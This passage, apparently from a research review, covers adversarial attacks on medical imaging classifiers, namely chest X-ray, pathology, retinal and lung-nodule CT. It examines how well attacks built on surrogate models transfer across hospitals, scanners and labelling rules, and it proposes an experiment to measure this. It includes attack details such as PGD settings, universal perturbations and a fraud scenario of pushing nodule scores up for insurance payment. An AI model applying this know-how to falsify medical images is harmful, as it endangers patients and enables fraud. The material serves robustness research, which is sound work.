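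These differences often reduce a classifier's ability to rank images only modestly. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested networks trained on the NIH collection (ChestX-ray14) on Stanford's CheXpert collection. On the eight findings that both collections label, a DenseNet-121's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824. The thresholds chosen on NIH images worked much less well on the Stanford images. The network detected 42% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, although its AUC for edema there was still above 0.82. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports something similar for a Thai system. Its AUC was 0.994 at its home hospital and 0.970 at 13 other hospitals, where it missed a third of the cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

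In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, networks trained on one public collection and tested on another mostly kept their sensitivity but produced more false positives. The drop in performance depended more on the pair of collections than on the architecture.

Hospitals and research teams also label their images differently. Software extracted the NIH and CheXpert labels from radiologists' written reports, and CheXpert's software can also mark a finding as uncertain. For PadChest, doctors labelled 27% of the reports by hand. For VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, radiologists examined the images themselves and agreed on the labels. The NIH-trained DenseNet-121 scored higher on VinDr-CXR than on NIH images (AUC 0.893 compared with 0.829), probably because the consensus labels contain fewer mistakes. The choice of cases also affects scores.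 In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for X-ray classifiers, every entry did better on 79 outside images from NIH than on PadChest images, but the organisers had specially screened those 79 and warn against concluding that outside data are easier.

Photographs from different retinal cameras vary in colour, sharpness and field of view. *AdvBlur* (2025) reports results by camera type for EyePACS, a large collection of retinal photographs. A network trained on one camera type correctly classified 81.7% of photographs from a second type but only 67.2% from a third. Some changes of camera evidently affect accuracy much more than others, although the patients may also have differed between cameras.

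Tissue slides go through more steps before they become images. A laboratory preserves the tissue, cuts it into thin slices and stains them, usually purple and pink, and then a scanner photographs the slide. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) tested a network that identifies how the tissue was preserved. The network was right for 89% of slides from its home institution, which used a Leica scanner, and for 81% of slides from another Leica model, but for only 56% from a Philips scanner and 50% from a 3DHISTECH scanner. The slides also came from different institutions, so the scanner may not explain the whole drop. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that Hamamatsu scanners are the most common in Asia, so an attacker who relies on a collection from another continent may well have images from a different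 brand of scanner from the defender's.

To separate the effect of the machine from that of the patient, researchers scan the same tissue on several scanners. *SCORPION* (2025) did this with 480 tissue samples and five scanners. The PLISM dataset covers 46 types of tissue in every combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used PLISM to test seven pathology foundation models, which are large encoders pretrained on huge numbers of slides without diagnostic labels. Given a patch of tissue from one scanner, the encoders identified the same spot in another scanner's image from 256 candidates 75% to 98% of the time. The rate was lower across stains, at 56% to 83%, partly because those images show neighbouring slices of tissue rather than the same slice.

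An encoder's features can change without harming the diagnosis. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) reports that when slides are rescanned, the AUC of such models stays largely stable but their predicted probabilities shift, much as with the X-ray classifiers.

### Ghamizi and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments

The closest thing to a cross-hospital transfer experiment on X-rays is *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* by Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023). They reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers. All 16 used a single dataset, and 11 considered only white-box attacks, which Ghamizi and colleagues regard as unrealistic against a particular hospital. They add a "graybox" attacker, who has the defender's dataset but not the model, and a black-box attacker, who has neither.

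They tested seven networks, each of which gives scores for 18 diseases. Six are DenseNet-121s, trained on NIH, CheXpert, PadChest, MIMIC (from a Boston hospital), RSNA, and a mixture of the first three. The seventh is a ResNet trained on the mixture. In the main experiment, they used each DenseNet as the surrogate for attacking all six, including itself. The attack was PGD with 25 steps and a perturbation size of 1/255, and every attacked image came from NIH. This experiment varies the attacker's training data while keeping the architecture fixed.

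An X-ray can show several diseases, and radiologists may disagree about which is most likely. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore compare lists instead of single answers. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ most probable diseases according to the labels, and $P_k$ the $k$ diseases to which the network gives the highest scores. The score for an image is

$$\text{acc}_k = \frac{|T_k \cap P_k|}{k}$$

With $k = 3$, a network that identifies two of three labelled diseases scores 2/3. The table gives the average scores after the attack, so lower scores mean the target is less accurate. The ranges cover the five surrogates trained on other data.

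| Target's training data | $k=1$, target as its own surrogate | $k=1$, other surrogates | $k=3$, target as its own surrogate | $k=3$, other surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 15.7–15.8% | 21.4% | 21.6–21.8% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 1.3–1.4% | 6.3% | 6.1–6.4% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 9.0–10.0% | 34.9% | 34.9–35.4% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 8.0–8.5% | 27.9% | 27.0–27.5% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 7.1–7.3% | 21.2% | 26.1–27.6% |
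| Mixture | 4.8% | 2.3–2.5% | 32.1% | 36.1–36.8% |

Against the NIH network, the $k=1$ results of the five other surrogates differ by only 0.15 percentage points, or about eight images out of 5,120. This could mean that it hardly matters which hospital the attacker's data come from, or that none of the attacks had any effect. Ghamizi and colleagues do not report $k=1$ scores for unaltered images, so readers cannot work out how much damage the attacks did, or what share of it a mismatched attack retained.

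Several results suggest the attacks had little effect. With $k=1$, the CheXpert, RSNA and mixture networks scored higher under a white-box attack than under an attack from any other network, which should not happen if the white-box attack works. The RSNA collection consists of NIH images that radiologists relabelled, yet the NIH surrogate did no better against the RSNA network than surrogates trained on images from Boston or Spain. The $k=1$ score also rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the attack got stronger. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect 25 steps were too few. However, the $k=3$ score fell from 34.6% at 0.5/255 to 13% at 4/255, so the larger perturbations did have an effect.

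The low scores may come partly from the metric. The labels only record whether each disease is present, so an X-ray with one disease has no second or third most probable disease, and arbitrary ones fill those places. Each network also has 18 outputs even if its training data lacked some of the labels, and an untrained output could rank at the top. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the NIH network is ten times as robust as the CheXpert network. However, the NIH network was the only one trained solely on images from the attacked source with that source's own labels, so it may already have been more accurate before the attack.

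Even with scores for unaltered images, the experiment would have no baseline for transfer between separate models trained on matched data, because its only matched attacks were crafted on the target itself.

Their second experiment varies only the test data. Each network is its own surrogate, and the attacked images come from NIH, CheXpert or PadChest. With $k=1$, the NIH network scored 13.8% on NIH images, 34.4% on CheXpert images and 3.3% on PadChest images. Networks were not consistently more robust on images from their own training source. Because all these attacks are white-box, the experiment does not test an attacker whose training data differs from the defender's.

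A third attack pushes the network towards predicting diseases that rarely occur with the one it first predicted. This reduced the NIH network's $k=1$ score from 13.8% to 2.7%, so the ordinary attack had left much of that network's accuracy intact despite having full access to it.

The study addresses disagreement between labellers only in its scoring. No experiment gives the same images two sets of labels, so the study cannot separate the effects of annotation shift from those of differences in machines and patients. The closest comparison is between the NIH and RSNA networks, which learned from the same hospital's X-rays with different labels, but RSNA covers only part of the NIH collection and fewer diseases. The study's advice to state how the surrogate's training distribution relates to the target's is more useful than its numerical results.

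### Other transfer experiments across institutions

Outside CT, hardly any other experiments train the surrogate and the target on data from different institutions. Researchers more often vary the architecture and keep the data the same. For example, in *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery* (2020), Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues altered the exposure of retinal photographs and transferred the attack between three architectures on one public dataset. No published experiment seems to have trained the surrogate on images from one type of retinal camera and the target on images from another.

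The gap remained in August 2026, when Pal, Narayanan and colleagues published *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. Their attack uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from a text prompt. The prompt contains a made-up word, and the attack adjusts that word's meaning until the classifier misclassifies the redrawn X-ray. For atelectasis, this lowered a DenseNet's AUC from 0.793 to 0.389. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the atelectasis test and 73.8% in a test with many diseases.

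The method needs the classifier's gradients, and Pal and colleagues leave testing transfer across institutions, devices and datasets to future work. Their attack did more damage than PGD in every comparison, but their PGD baseline seems weak. Their PGD lowered a ResNet's AUC for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas white-box PGD reduced the accuracy of Finlayson and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier to zero.

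The best evidence across institutions comes from tissue images. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attacked seven foundation models from several developers. Developers mostly train such models on private slides from one institution or a few health systems, so the models' training data differ far more than two random halves of one archive would.

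The attack computes a single noise pattern that works on any image. Using 900 patches of bowel tissue, it adjusts the pattern to make one encoder's features for the altered patches as different as possible from those for the originals. This took about 13 minutes on one graphics processor. The attacker then adds the same pattern to new images and sends them to other encoders, each of which feeds a simple classifier for nine tissue types.

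A pattern computed on the encoder UNI2-h lowered that encoder's accuracy from 97.4% to 12.3%. It also lowered the accuracy of Paige's Virchow2 from 97.2% to 25.5%, and that of Prov-GigaPath (Microsoft and the Providence health system) from 96.4% to 48.7%. These two drops are 84% and 56% as large as the drop for UNI2-h. These shares compare different targets, so they are not retained effects.

The pattern also worked on tissue from other collections and on two convolutional networks. On a lung and colon dataset, one of these networks fell from 92.8% to 46.9%. An earlier version of the study, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), argues that the separately trained encoders have all learned to represent tissue in a similar way and so share a weakness. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the damage came from the pattern itself.

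The experiment shows that separate training data do not make an encoder safe, but measuring how much they help would require a second encoder trained on UNI2-h's own slides. The seven encoders also have closely related architectures, and their simple classifiers all learned from the same labelled patches, so a hospital that trained its classifier on its own labels might be somewhat harder to attack. The perturbation size was 20/255, and even 16/255 can degrade an image, but the random-noise test makes degradation alone an unlikely explanation for the results.

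### From falling accuracy to failing attacks

Few studies have directly tested whether attacks weaken between hospitals, but the fall in accuracy between hospitals gives some reason to expect it. A surrogate that ranks the defender's images poorly has not learned the features that separate disease from health in them, so its gradient will often point in the wrong direction. Networks also learn features specific to a hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten foundation models, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the features of nine of them predicted a slide's hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy. Some of the models' classification errors came from confusing a tissue's type with its hospital. An attack on a hospital-specific feature would have little effect on a target that never learned it.

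In federated learning, several institutions train one model together without pooling their data. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) studied a participant who secretly uses its own data to attack the shared model, and found that attacks transferred less well when the participants' data differed more. This is indirect evidence, because the images were not medical and the attacker's data had helped to train the target, which would not be true of an outsider's data. *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (2023) warns that standardized data processing makes hospitals' data more alike and so helps attacks transfer.

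However, much of the loss in performance between hospitals comes from thresholds. If a scanner lowers a classifier's log-odds of disease by the same amount for every image, the classifier can miss nearly every case of edema. But this shift, like a change in class balance, doesn't alter the gradient of the log-odds, so an attacker could still use the classifier as a surrogate. The change in AUC is a better guide to its usefulness as a surrogate, and for the NIH and Thai classifiers it was only 0.02 to 0.03. Even AUC depends on the labels used for scoring, as the higher result on VinDr-CXR shows, whereas the quality of the test labels doesn't affect a surrogate's gradient for a given image and attack label.

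The inference would also fail if images from all hospitals share fragile features. Two classifiers may disagree about difficult cases, lowering accuracy at the new hospital, but still rely on the same faint textures for the rest. The tissue attack of Wang, Yang and colleagues suggests that such features exist and that an attacker can find them without the defender's slides. Conversely, many different features may each be enough for a correct diagnosis, so a surrogate could be accurate at the defender's hospital while relying on features that the target does not use.

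The target may also be the weaker model. A commercial classifier, for example, may receive images from hundreds of clinics whose machines were not represented in its training data. Its margins on those images may be small, in which case even a poorly aligned attack can succeed. Attacks could therefore succeed more often at the same hospitals where the classifier's accuracy falls.

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) found a hint of this in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*. They trained networks on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American collection, and ran white-box attacks on slides from hospitals in Aachen and Bern. The kidney cancer network had an AUC of 0.960 on the outside slides, and a weak PGD attack lowered it only to 0.919. The same attack lowered the stomach cancer network's AUC from 0.782 to 0.380. The weaker network was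 much easier to fool, but it had also trained on far fewer patients (191 compared with 897) and had a different task. They did not attack slides from the training collection for comparison, so the unfamiliar hospitals may not be the reason for the difference.

Collections like PLISM would allow a much cleaner test, which no one seems to have run. A researcher could train two surrogates on images of the same pieces of tissue, one using the defender's scanner and the other using a different scanner. Both would then be used to attack a target trained on other tissue. The surrogates' training images would share the same patients, stains and labels, so with enough training runs, any consistent difference between their attacks would come from the scanner. The main drawback is that PLISM labels tissue types, not diseases.

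## Lung nodule classifiers: scanner manufacturer, acquisition and annotation

A lung nodule classifier takes the part of a CT scan around a nodule and estimates whether the nodule is cancer. No published study seems to have attacked such a classifier through a surrogate trained on another manufacturer's scans or on a different nodule collection. This fits the general shortage of medical black-box studies that Dong and colleagues describe. The nearest medical evidence comes from Bortsova and colleagues, who split patients between the attacker's and defender's training data but did not include CT.

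The experiment is feasible, however, because the main public nodule collection, LIDC-IDRI, records the scanner's manufacturer, the scan settings and several radiologists' opinions of the same nodule. Those records also give some idea of what the experiment would find.

### The LIDC-IDRI collection

*The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes a collection of 1,018 chest CT scans from 1,010 patients, assembled by seven academic centres and eight companies. Anyone can download the scans from The Cancer Imaging Archive, so an attacker and a developer may both train on them. The centres took the scans from their own archives and deliberately included a wide range of scanners and settings. Some scans were taken for diagnosis, others for low-dose cancer screening.

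Four of the 12 participating radiologists read each scan. Each first marked the scan alone, then saw the other three's anonymous marks and could revise their own. They did not have to agree. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more, 928 got that mark from all four and 777 from only one.

Each radiologist who marked a nodule of this size rated its likelihood of malignancy from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), with 3 meaning indeterminate. A nodule can therefore have one to four ratings. The radiologists had no clinical information and rated every nodule as if the patient were a 60-year-old male smoker.

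The scans vary widely:

| Property | Number of scans or range |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | GE 670, Siemens 205, Philips 74, Toshiba 69 |
| Slice thickness | 0.6 to 5 mm; most often 1.25 mm (349), 2.5 mm (322), 2 mm (124) or 3 mm (117) |
| Tube voltage | 120 kV (818), 140 kV (100), 135 kV (69), 130 kV (31) |
| Tube current | 40 to 627 mA, average 222 mA |
| Reconstruction kernel | Soft 67, standard 560, slightly enhancing 264, overenhancing 127 |

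### How the settings change a nodule's texture

A CT scanner measures how strongly each small block of tissue, or voxel, absorbs X-rays. It reports the result in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0.

Each voxel's value is an average over the slice's thickness. If half of a voxel is solid nodule at 30 HU and half is lung tissue at −850 HU, its value is −410 HU. A thick slice therefore blurs a nodule's upper and lower edges and can make a small solid nodule look hazy. A 5 mm nodule fills four 1.25 mm slices but two 2.5 mm slices. Thick slices also contain less noise, because more X-rays contribute to each voxel.

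Radiation dose mainly affects noise, the random grain in the image. Noise falls with the square root of the dose, and dose is proportional to tube current if nothing else changes. A scan at 40 mA would have about four times as much noise as one at 627 mA. Tube voltage also affects contrast, so calcium, which is often a sign that a nodule is benign, looks less bright at higher voltages.

The reconstruction kernel is a filter that the scanner's software applies when it turns raw measurements into an image. A soft kernel reduces noise but also blurs the nodule's edge. An enhancing kernel sharpens the edge, making the fine spikes around some cancers easier to see, but it also amplifies noise that looks like those spikes.

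Fine texture matters to attacks as well as to diagnosis. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) reports white-box attacks on a network that detects faint cylinders in a plastic test object. All the images came from one Siemens scanner at eight dose levels. FGSM changed up to 75% of the network's classifications. In the successful attacks, most overall image statistics stayed stable, but certain texture measurements shifted consistently. If nodule classifiers have the same weakness, the attacker's and defender's models may differ most in how they use the features that the attack exploits.

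Training can also make networks less sensitive to such differences. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* reports that a detector trained on scans from several institutions found artificial nodules reliably regardless of noise level. A target or surrogate trained on varied scans may rely less on any one scanner's texture.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that a different kernel alone would not stop an attack. Suppose the target relies equally on a nodule's coarse shape and its fine texture, so its gradient is (1, 1). The attacker's kernel doubles the contrast of the fine texture. A surrogate that has learned the same relation between anatomy and cancer then needs only half the weight on texture, and its gradient is (1, 0.5). If the limit is on the perturbation's total length, the share of the white-box effect that gets through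 is again the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.95$$

Even if the attacker's kernel removed the fine texture completely, the surrogate's gradient would be (1, 0) and the share would still be 0.71. This case is idealized, since real networks trained on a few hundred nodules will not learn exactly the same relation.

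A bigger problem for the attacker is a false association between acquisition settings and disease. Screening scans use a lower dose than diagnostic scans, which makes them grainier, and they contain fewer cancers. A surrogate trained on both could learn to treat grain as a sign that a nodule is benign. Part of its perturbation would then add or remove grain, which would not help fool a target trained only on diagnostic scans.

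### Why a split by radiologist is impossible

LIDC-IDRI does not allow the obvious test of annotation shift, which is to train the surrogate on one radiologist's ratings and the target on another's. The file for each scan contains four sets of marks but no names, and the order of the radiologists changes between files, so the first reader in one file may be the third in the next. Armato and colleagues say that the collection cannot support studies of a reader's consistency.

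A researcher can still construct two artificial readers from the nodules with several ratings, a lenient one that gives each nodule its lowest rating and a suspicious one that gives it its highest. These readers would disagree more than two typical radiologists do, because they take the extremes of up to four opinions. They would differ mainly in strictness, so the experiment would provide little evidence about radiologists who look for different signs of cancer.

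### What to do with rating 3

Most classifiers need a yes-or-no label, so each team must decide how to convert the ratings. The hardest choice is what to do with rating 3, and it affects many nodules. *Computer-aided detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx) system for lung cancer* used 1,109 LIDC-IDRI nodules on which at least two radiologists agreed, and 323 of them, or 29%, had this rating. Three simple rules would give very different datasets:

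| Treatment of rating 3 | Benign nodules | Malignant nodules | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 450 | 336 | 43% |
| Count as benign | 773 | 336 | 30% |
| Count as malignant | 450 | 659 | 59% |

Teams also differ in which radiologists' marks and which nodules they keep. In *A Series-Based Deep Learning Approach to Lung Nodule Image Classification*, Balcı, Batrancea and colleagues (2023) used only the marks of the radiologist who had marked the most lesions in each scan, which gave them 1,944 nodules. They then dropped nodules that were rated 3 or were not solid, which left 897. An attacker and a defender could therefore both download LIDC-IDRI and still end up with mismatched training data.

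Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Lung nodule malignancy classification with associated pulmonary fibrosis*, trained the same network under two of these rules. It reached 91.57% accuracy and an AUC of 0.95 when they left out nodules rated 3, and 85.11% and 0.90 when they counted those nodules as benign.

The test nodules also changed, so the drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the second rule produces a worse classifier. If 29% of the test nodules had the indeterminate rating of 3, as in the sample of 1,109, and accuracy on the others stayed at 91.57%, an accuracy of about 69% on the indeterminate nodules would explain the whole drop. Lower accuracy on these nodules is to be expected, because radiologists found them hard to judge.

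Leaving out nodules rated 3 changes which images are in the dataset and the share that are malignant, but no nodule gets opposite labels under the two rules. The difference between the rules is therefore not an annotation shift in the strict sense, which would occur if one team counted rating 3 as benign and another as malignant.

If an attacker labels nodules with the indeterminate rating of 3 as malignant and the defender labels them as benign, the attack pushes their scores towards benign, which is the answer the target already gives. The same problem arises with grade 1 eye disease. If an attack using the defender's labels would flip 60% of nodules of every kind, and 29% of nodules have rating 3, the attack with mismatched labels would flip only about 43%.

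The surrogate's lower threshold also matters if the attack stops as soon as the surrogate's answer changes. An attack that fakes a cancer may then stop before it fools the target model, but one that hides a cancer will go further than necessary and so is more likely to succeed.

These mistakes matter less for fraud than for a benchmark. Someone who wants an insurer to pay for surgery knows that the score has to go up, whatever the nodule's label, and can use the full perturbation size instead of stopping early. The rule then affects the attack only through the surrogate's gradient. An attacker who left out rating 3 would train the surrogate on no examples near the boundary, so its gradient is probably least reliable there. But nodules near the boundary have small margins, so they need only a small perturbation.

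### Labels from pathology

A malignancy rating describes how suspicious a nodule looks, whereas a biopsy examines its cells. The two can disagree because a slow-growing cancer may look smooth and harmless, and a scar may have the spiky outline of a tumour. A surrogate trained on ratings learns what makes radiologists suspicious, while a target trained on biopsy results can learn signs that radiologists overlook. Their gradients may therefore point in different directions, and changing the threshold would not correct this.

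LIDC-IDRI has diagnoses for only 268 scans. These diagnoses may come from a biopsy, surgery, the nodule's response or progression, or two years without growth. Armato and colleagues recorded them per patient, without matching them to particular nodules. If a patient with lung cancer has three nodules, the record does not establish which are malignant. A researcher could use only patients with a single nodule, but that would leave a small sample. Doctors also tend to biopsy nodules that look suspicious, so a collection with proven diagnoses usually differs from one without them in its nodules as well as its labels.

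Liu and colleagues also used a hospital's own collection, with labels from biopsies and radiologists' reports. Their network reached an AUC of 0.83 when they trained it only on the hospital's scans, and only slightly more, 0.84, when they first trained it on the public LIDC-IDRI nodules. The gain may have been small because the two datasets were labelled differently, because the hospital had selected many patients with scarred lungs, or because its 1,088 cases were enough to train the network.

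The attacker's and defender's training images may also differ in whether they include the tissue around each nodule. When the researchers removed this tissue in their experiment, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.78. The network's decision apparently depended partly on the tissue, although the results varied considerably between test rounds. Some developers remove it before training. A surrogate trained on such images would have learned nothing about the surrounding pixels, even if the target used them.

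### The attacks so far

The best-documented attack on a nodule classifier is by Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*. They trained a VGG16 on 2,600 LIDC-IDRI nodules, using two thirds for training and one third for testing. The labels came from pathology where it was available and otherwise from the radiologists' consensus. This was its accuracy under attack:

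| Perturbation size (pixels from 0 to 1) | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.41% | 75.41% |
| 0.001 | 51.98% | 41.84% |
| 0.002 | 34.62% | 26.92% |
| 0.004 | 31.12% | 25.64% |
| 0.006 | 31.59% | 25.64% |

A PGD perturbation of 0.004, about 1/255, cut accuracy by 49.8 percentage points, to 25.6%. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still cites the 25.6% figure as evidence that cancer classifiers are fragile.

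The attack was probably even more effective than that figure suggests. Joel and colleagues also attacked classifiers for mammograms and brain scans, whose accuracy levelled off at 23.57% and 6.36%. Those are exactly the shares of images that the classifiers got wrong before the attack, as would happen if PGD flipped every answer, including the wrong ones. An attack does this if it pushes images away from the model's own prediction instead of the true label, as Balli and colleagues did on purpose.

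For nodules, the classifier's initial error rate was 24.59%, very close to its 25.64% accuracy under attack. If the same explanation applies and PGD turned the initial errors into correct classifications, it also flipped up to 98.6% of the nodules that the classifier had got right. Dividing the fall in accuracy by the original accuracy would give only 66%.

None of these experiments tests transfer. Joel and colleagues describe no separate surrogate model, so the attacker had the defender's network as well as the defender's data. Training on adversarial examples raised accuracy under PGD at 0.002 from 26.92% to 67.72%, but they tested this defence against an attacker with the same kind of full access.

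One of their side results bears on mismatched data. The fifth of the test nodules that were easiest to flip all needed a perturbation of less than 0.0003. If a perturbation's effect grows linearly with its size, a surrogate that achieves only a tenth of the white-box effect could flip such a nodule with a perturbation of 0.003, which is still below 1/255. Even a badly mismatched surrogate might therefore succeed on many of these nodules. The classifier's accuracy rose to 81.31% when they were excluded, so it misclassified them more often than the rest. A better classifier might have fewer nodules that are this easy to flip.

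The attacker can compensate for a poor surrogate with a larger perturbation, but this makes the attack easier to detect. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, a follow-up that also used a VGG16 for lung CT, found that programs for detecting altered images became more accurate as the perturbation grew.

*CT-GAN* (2019) added and removed nodules in LIDC-IDRI scans, then tested the altered scans on three radiologists and on the screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017. According to *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), its image generator learned from 888 LIDC-IDRI scans and redrew a cube of 32 voxels on each side. This attack needs no gradient from a surrogate classifier, because it changes the visible evidence of disease. Differences in training data would hinder it mainly if the generated tissue looked wrong for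 the defender's scanner.

*Extracting and Leveraging Nodule Features with Lung Inpainting for Local Feature Augmentation* (2020) trained a generator to produce realistic patches that change a nodule classifier's prediction, mainly to create extra training images. *No Surprises* (2020) added adversarial examples to the training data of a nodule detector for low-dose CT. Neither experiment estimates how much a data mismatch weakens a transferred attack.

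### A manufacturer is also a hospital and a protocol

Splitting LIDC-IDRI by manufacturer to fill this gap would also partly split the patients by hospital, because each hospital buys particular machines and has its own protocols. Armato and colleagues do not say how many scans from each manufacturer's machines came from each hospital.

Their totals suggest that scan settings are closely tied to the manufacturer. Toshiba machines made 69 scans, and 69 scans used a tube voltage of 135 kV. GE machines made 670 scans, and 671 scans had a slice thickness of 1.25 or 2.5 mm, both standard on GE scanners. The paper does not cross-tabulate manufacturer and settings, but the two counts in each pair probably cover almost the same scans. *LoDoPaB-CT, a benchmark dataset for low-dose computed tomography reconstruction* notes that the reconstruction filters, or kernels, also depended on the manufacturer.

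If a surrogate trained on Siemens scans attacks a GE-trained target less successfully than a surrogate trained on other GE scans, the cause could be the detector, slice thickness, reconstruction kernel, dose or patients. Measuring the combined effect may be enough for a defender who only wants to know whether an attacker with another hospital's data would fail. But the defender can't learn from it which difference provides the protection, or whether an attacker could remove that difference by filtering the training images.

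### A design for the missing experiment

Only the GE and Siemens groups are large enough for a useful comparison. Siemens is the smaller, with 205 scans, so the researcher would also choose 205 GE scans.

1. Keep one scan per patient. Match each Siemens patient with a GE patient who has a nodule of similar size and malignancy rating, and a scan of similar slice thickness. Exact matches on thickness will be rare, so use two bands, up to 1.5 mm and from 2 to 3 mm, and drop the few thicker scans.
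2. Divide each manufacturer's patients into five groups of about 41. In each round, use one group for testing and divide the other four equally between a target and a surrogate. Over five rounds, every patient serves in the test set once. All of a patient's nodules stay together, a precaution that *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans* also took in its LIDC-IDRI split.
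3. Resample every scan to voxels of 1 mm on each side. The original pixels range from 0.461 to 0.977 mm, so a 10 mm nodule can be anywhere from 10 to 22 pixels wide.
4. Apply the same intensity window to all scans, such as the one that Balcı and colleagues used, which is 1,600 HU wide and centred on −600.
5. Train targets and surrogates with the same architecture and settings, then attack each target's own manufacturer's test nodules through both surrogates.
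6. Swap the manufacturers, so that Siemens-trained targets also face GE-trained surrogates, and repeat with new random seeds.

The attacker and defender need to share a window so that the same perturbation limit allows the same change in HU. A limit of 2/255 allows changes of up to 12.5 HU with a 1,600 HU window, but only 3.1 HU with a 400 HU window. If they used different windows, the limit would have to be in HU.

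Resampling makes the voxels equal in size but cannot restore the detail that a thick slice has averaged away. Blurring the thin scans to match the thick ones would be stricter, but it would lose some information about small nodules. Another option is to use a network that creates thin slices from thick ones, as in *Improved Consistency of Lung Nodule Categorization in CT Scans*. But that network was trained mostly on Siemens scans, so it could give GE images a Siemens-like texture and hide the difference under study.

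The experiment would have limited precision. LIDC-IDRI averages 2.6 nodules per scan, so each training set of 82 patients would have about 215 nodules, and the five test groups together would have about 540. If the target classified 80% of these correctly, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two success rates near 50% would be about 7 percentage points. Variation between training runs and similarities between nodules in the same patient would widen that margin. Matching would also remove some patients. With so little data, the networks would probably need pretraining, which can itself strengthen transfer, so the researcher should report results with and without it.

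Annotation needs its own comparisons, with the manufacturer held constant. For a GE-trained target that counts rating 3 as benign, the surrogates could be:

| Surrogate's scans | Surrogate's treatment of rating 3 | What differs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| GE | Benign | Only the patients |
| Siemens | Benign | Patients and everything tied to the manufacturer |
| GE | Malignant | Patients and labelling rule |
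| GE | Left out | Patients and selection of nodules |
| Siemens | Malignant | Patients, manufacturer and labelling rule |

Each of the last four rows can be compared with the first because they share the same sampling difference. The final row would show whether the effects of manufacturer and labelling add up or overlap. All the surrogates, including the one trained without rating 3, should have training sets of the same size.

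The researcher should attack each nodule once using the surrogate's own label and once with the direction fixed in advance as "hide cancer" or "fake cancer". If the surrogate that counts rating 3 as malignant does badly only in the first test, its labels sent the attack in the wrong direction, but its gradient was still useful. If it does badly in both, the labelling rule has changed what the network learned.

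### Separating the scanner from everything else

Matching cannot remove differences between hospitals, but comparing scans from one manufacturer avoids some of the problem. At least 110 GE scans must have used a non-standard kernel, because 458 scans in the collection did and only 348 came from other manufacturers. A researcher could train one surrogate on GE scans with standard kernels and another on GE scans with enhancing kernels, if there are enough of the latter. Hospitals may still prefer different kernels.

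Altering the scans artificially would isolate the effect of image differences more cleanly, because the patients, hospitals and labels would be identical. The researcher could train two surrogates on the same patients, one on the original images and one on copies that had been sharpened or had noise added. LoDoPaB-CT already uses LIDC-IDRI scans to simulate low-dose measurements. However, simulation reproduces only the differences that the researcher thought to include.

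More data would improve precision. The National Lung Screening Trial collected scans at 33 American institutions under a strict protocol, which should reduce the differences in dose and settings. *Improved Consistency of Lung Nodule Categorization in CT Scans* selected 28,628 of its scans with 1 mm slices: 18,243 from Siemens, 4,747 from Philips, 2,931 from Canon (formerly Toshiba) and 2,707 from GE. The GE group, the smallest, is 13 times as large as the Siemens group in LIDC-IDRI. But Armato and colleagues note that the trial's images came without descriptions of the individual lesions, so someone would first have to locate and label the nodules. Patients could also have had several yearly scans, so splitting by patient is essential.

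## Attacks made without medical training data

The attacker in the lung nodule experiments would have CT scans to learn from. Other attackers may have no medical images except the one they want to falsify, so they must train a surrogate on everyday photographs or download a network someone else has trained. If mismatched training data protects a medical classifier, the protection should be strongest against these attackers.

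### One change for every image

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that an attacker adds to every image, instead of computing a new change for each. The noise pattern that fooled several tissue encoders was of this kind. The usual measure of its effect is the fooling rate:

$$R_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\left[C(x+\rho) \neq C(x)\right]$$

Here $C(x)$ is the classifier's prediction for image $x$, $\rho$ is the perturbation, $N$ is the number of test images, and the bracket equals 1 when the prediction changes. Unlike the attack success rate, the fooling rate also counts changes that correct a mistake.

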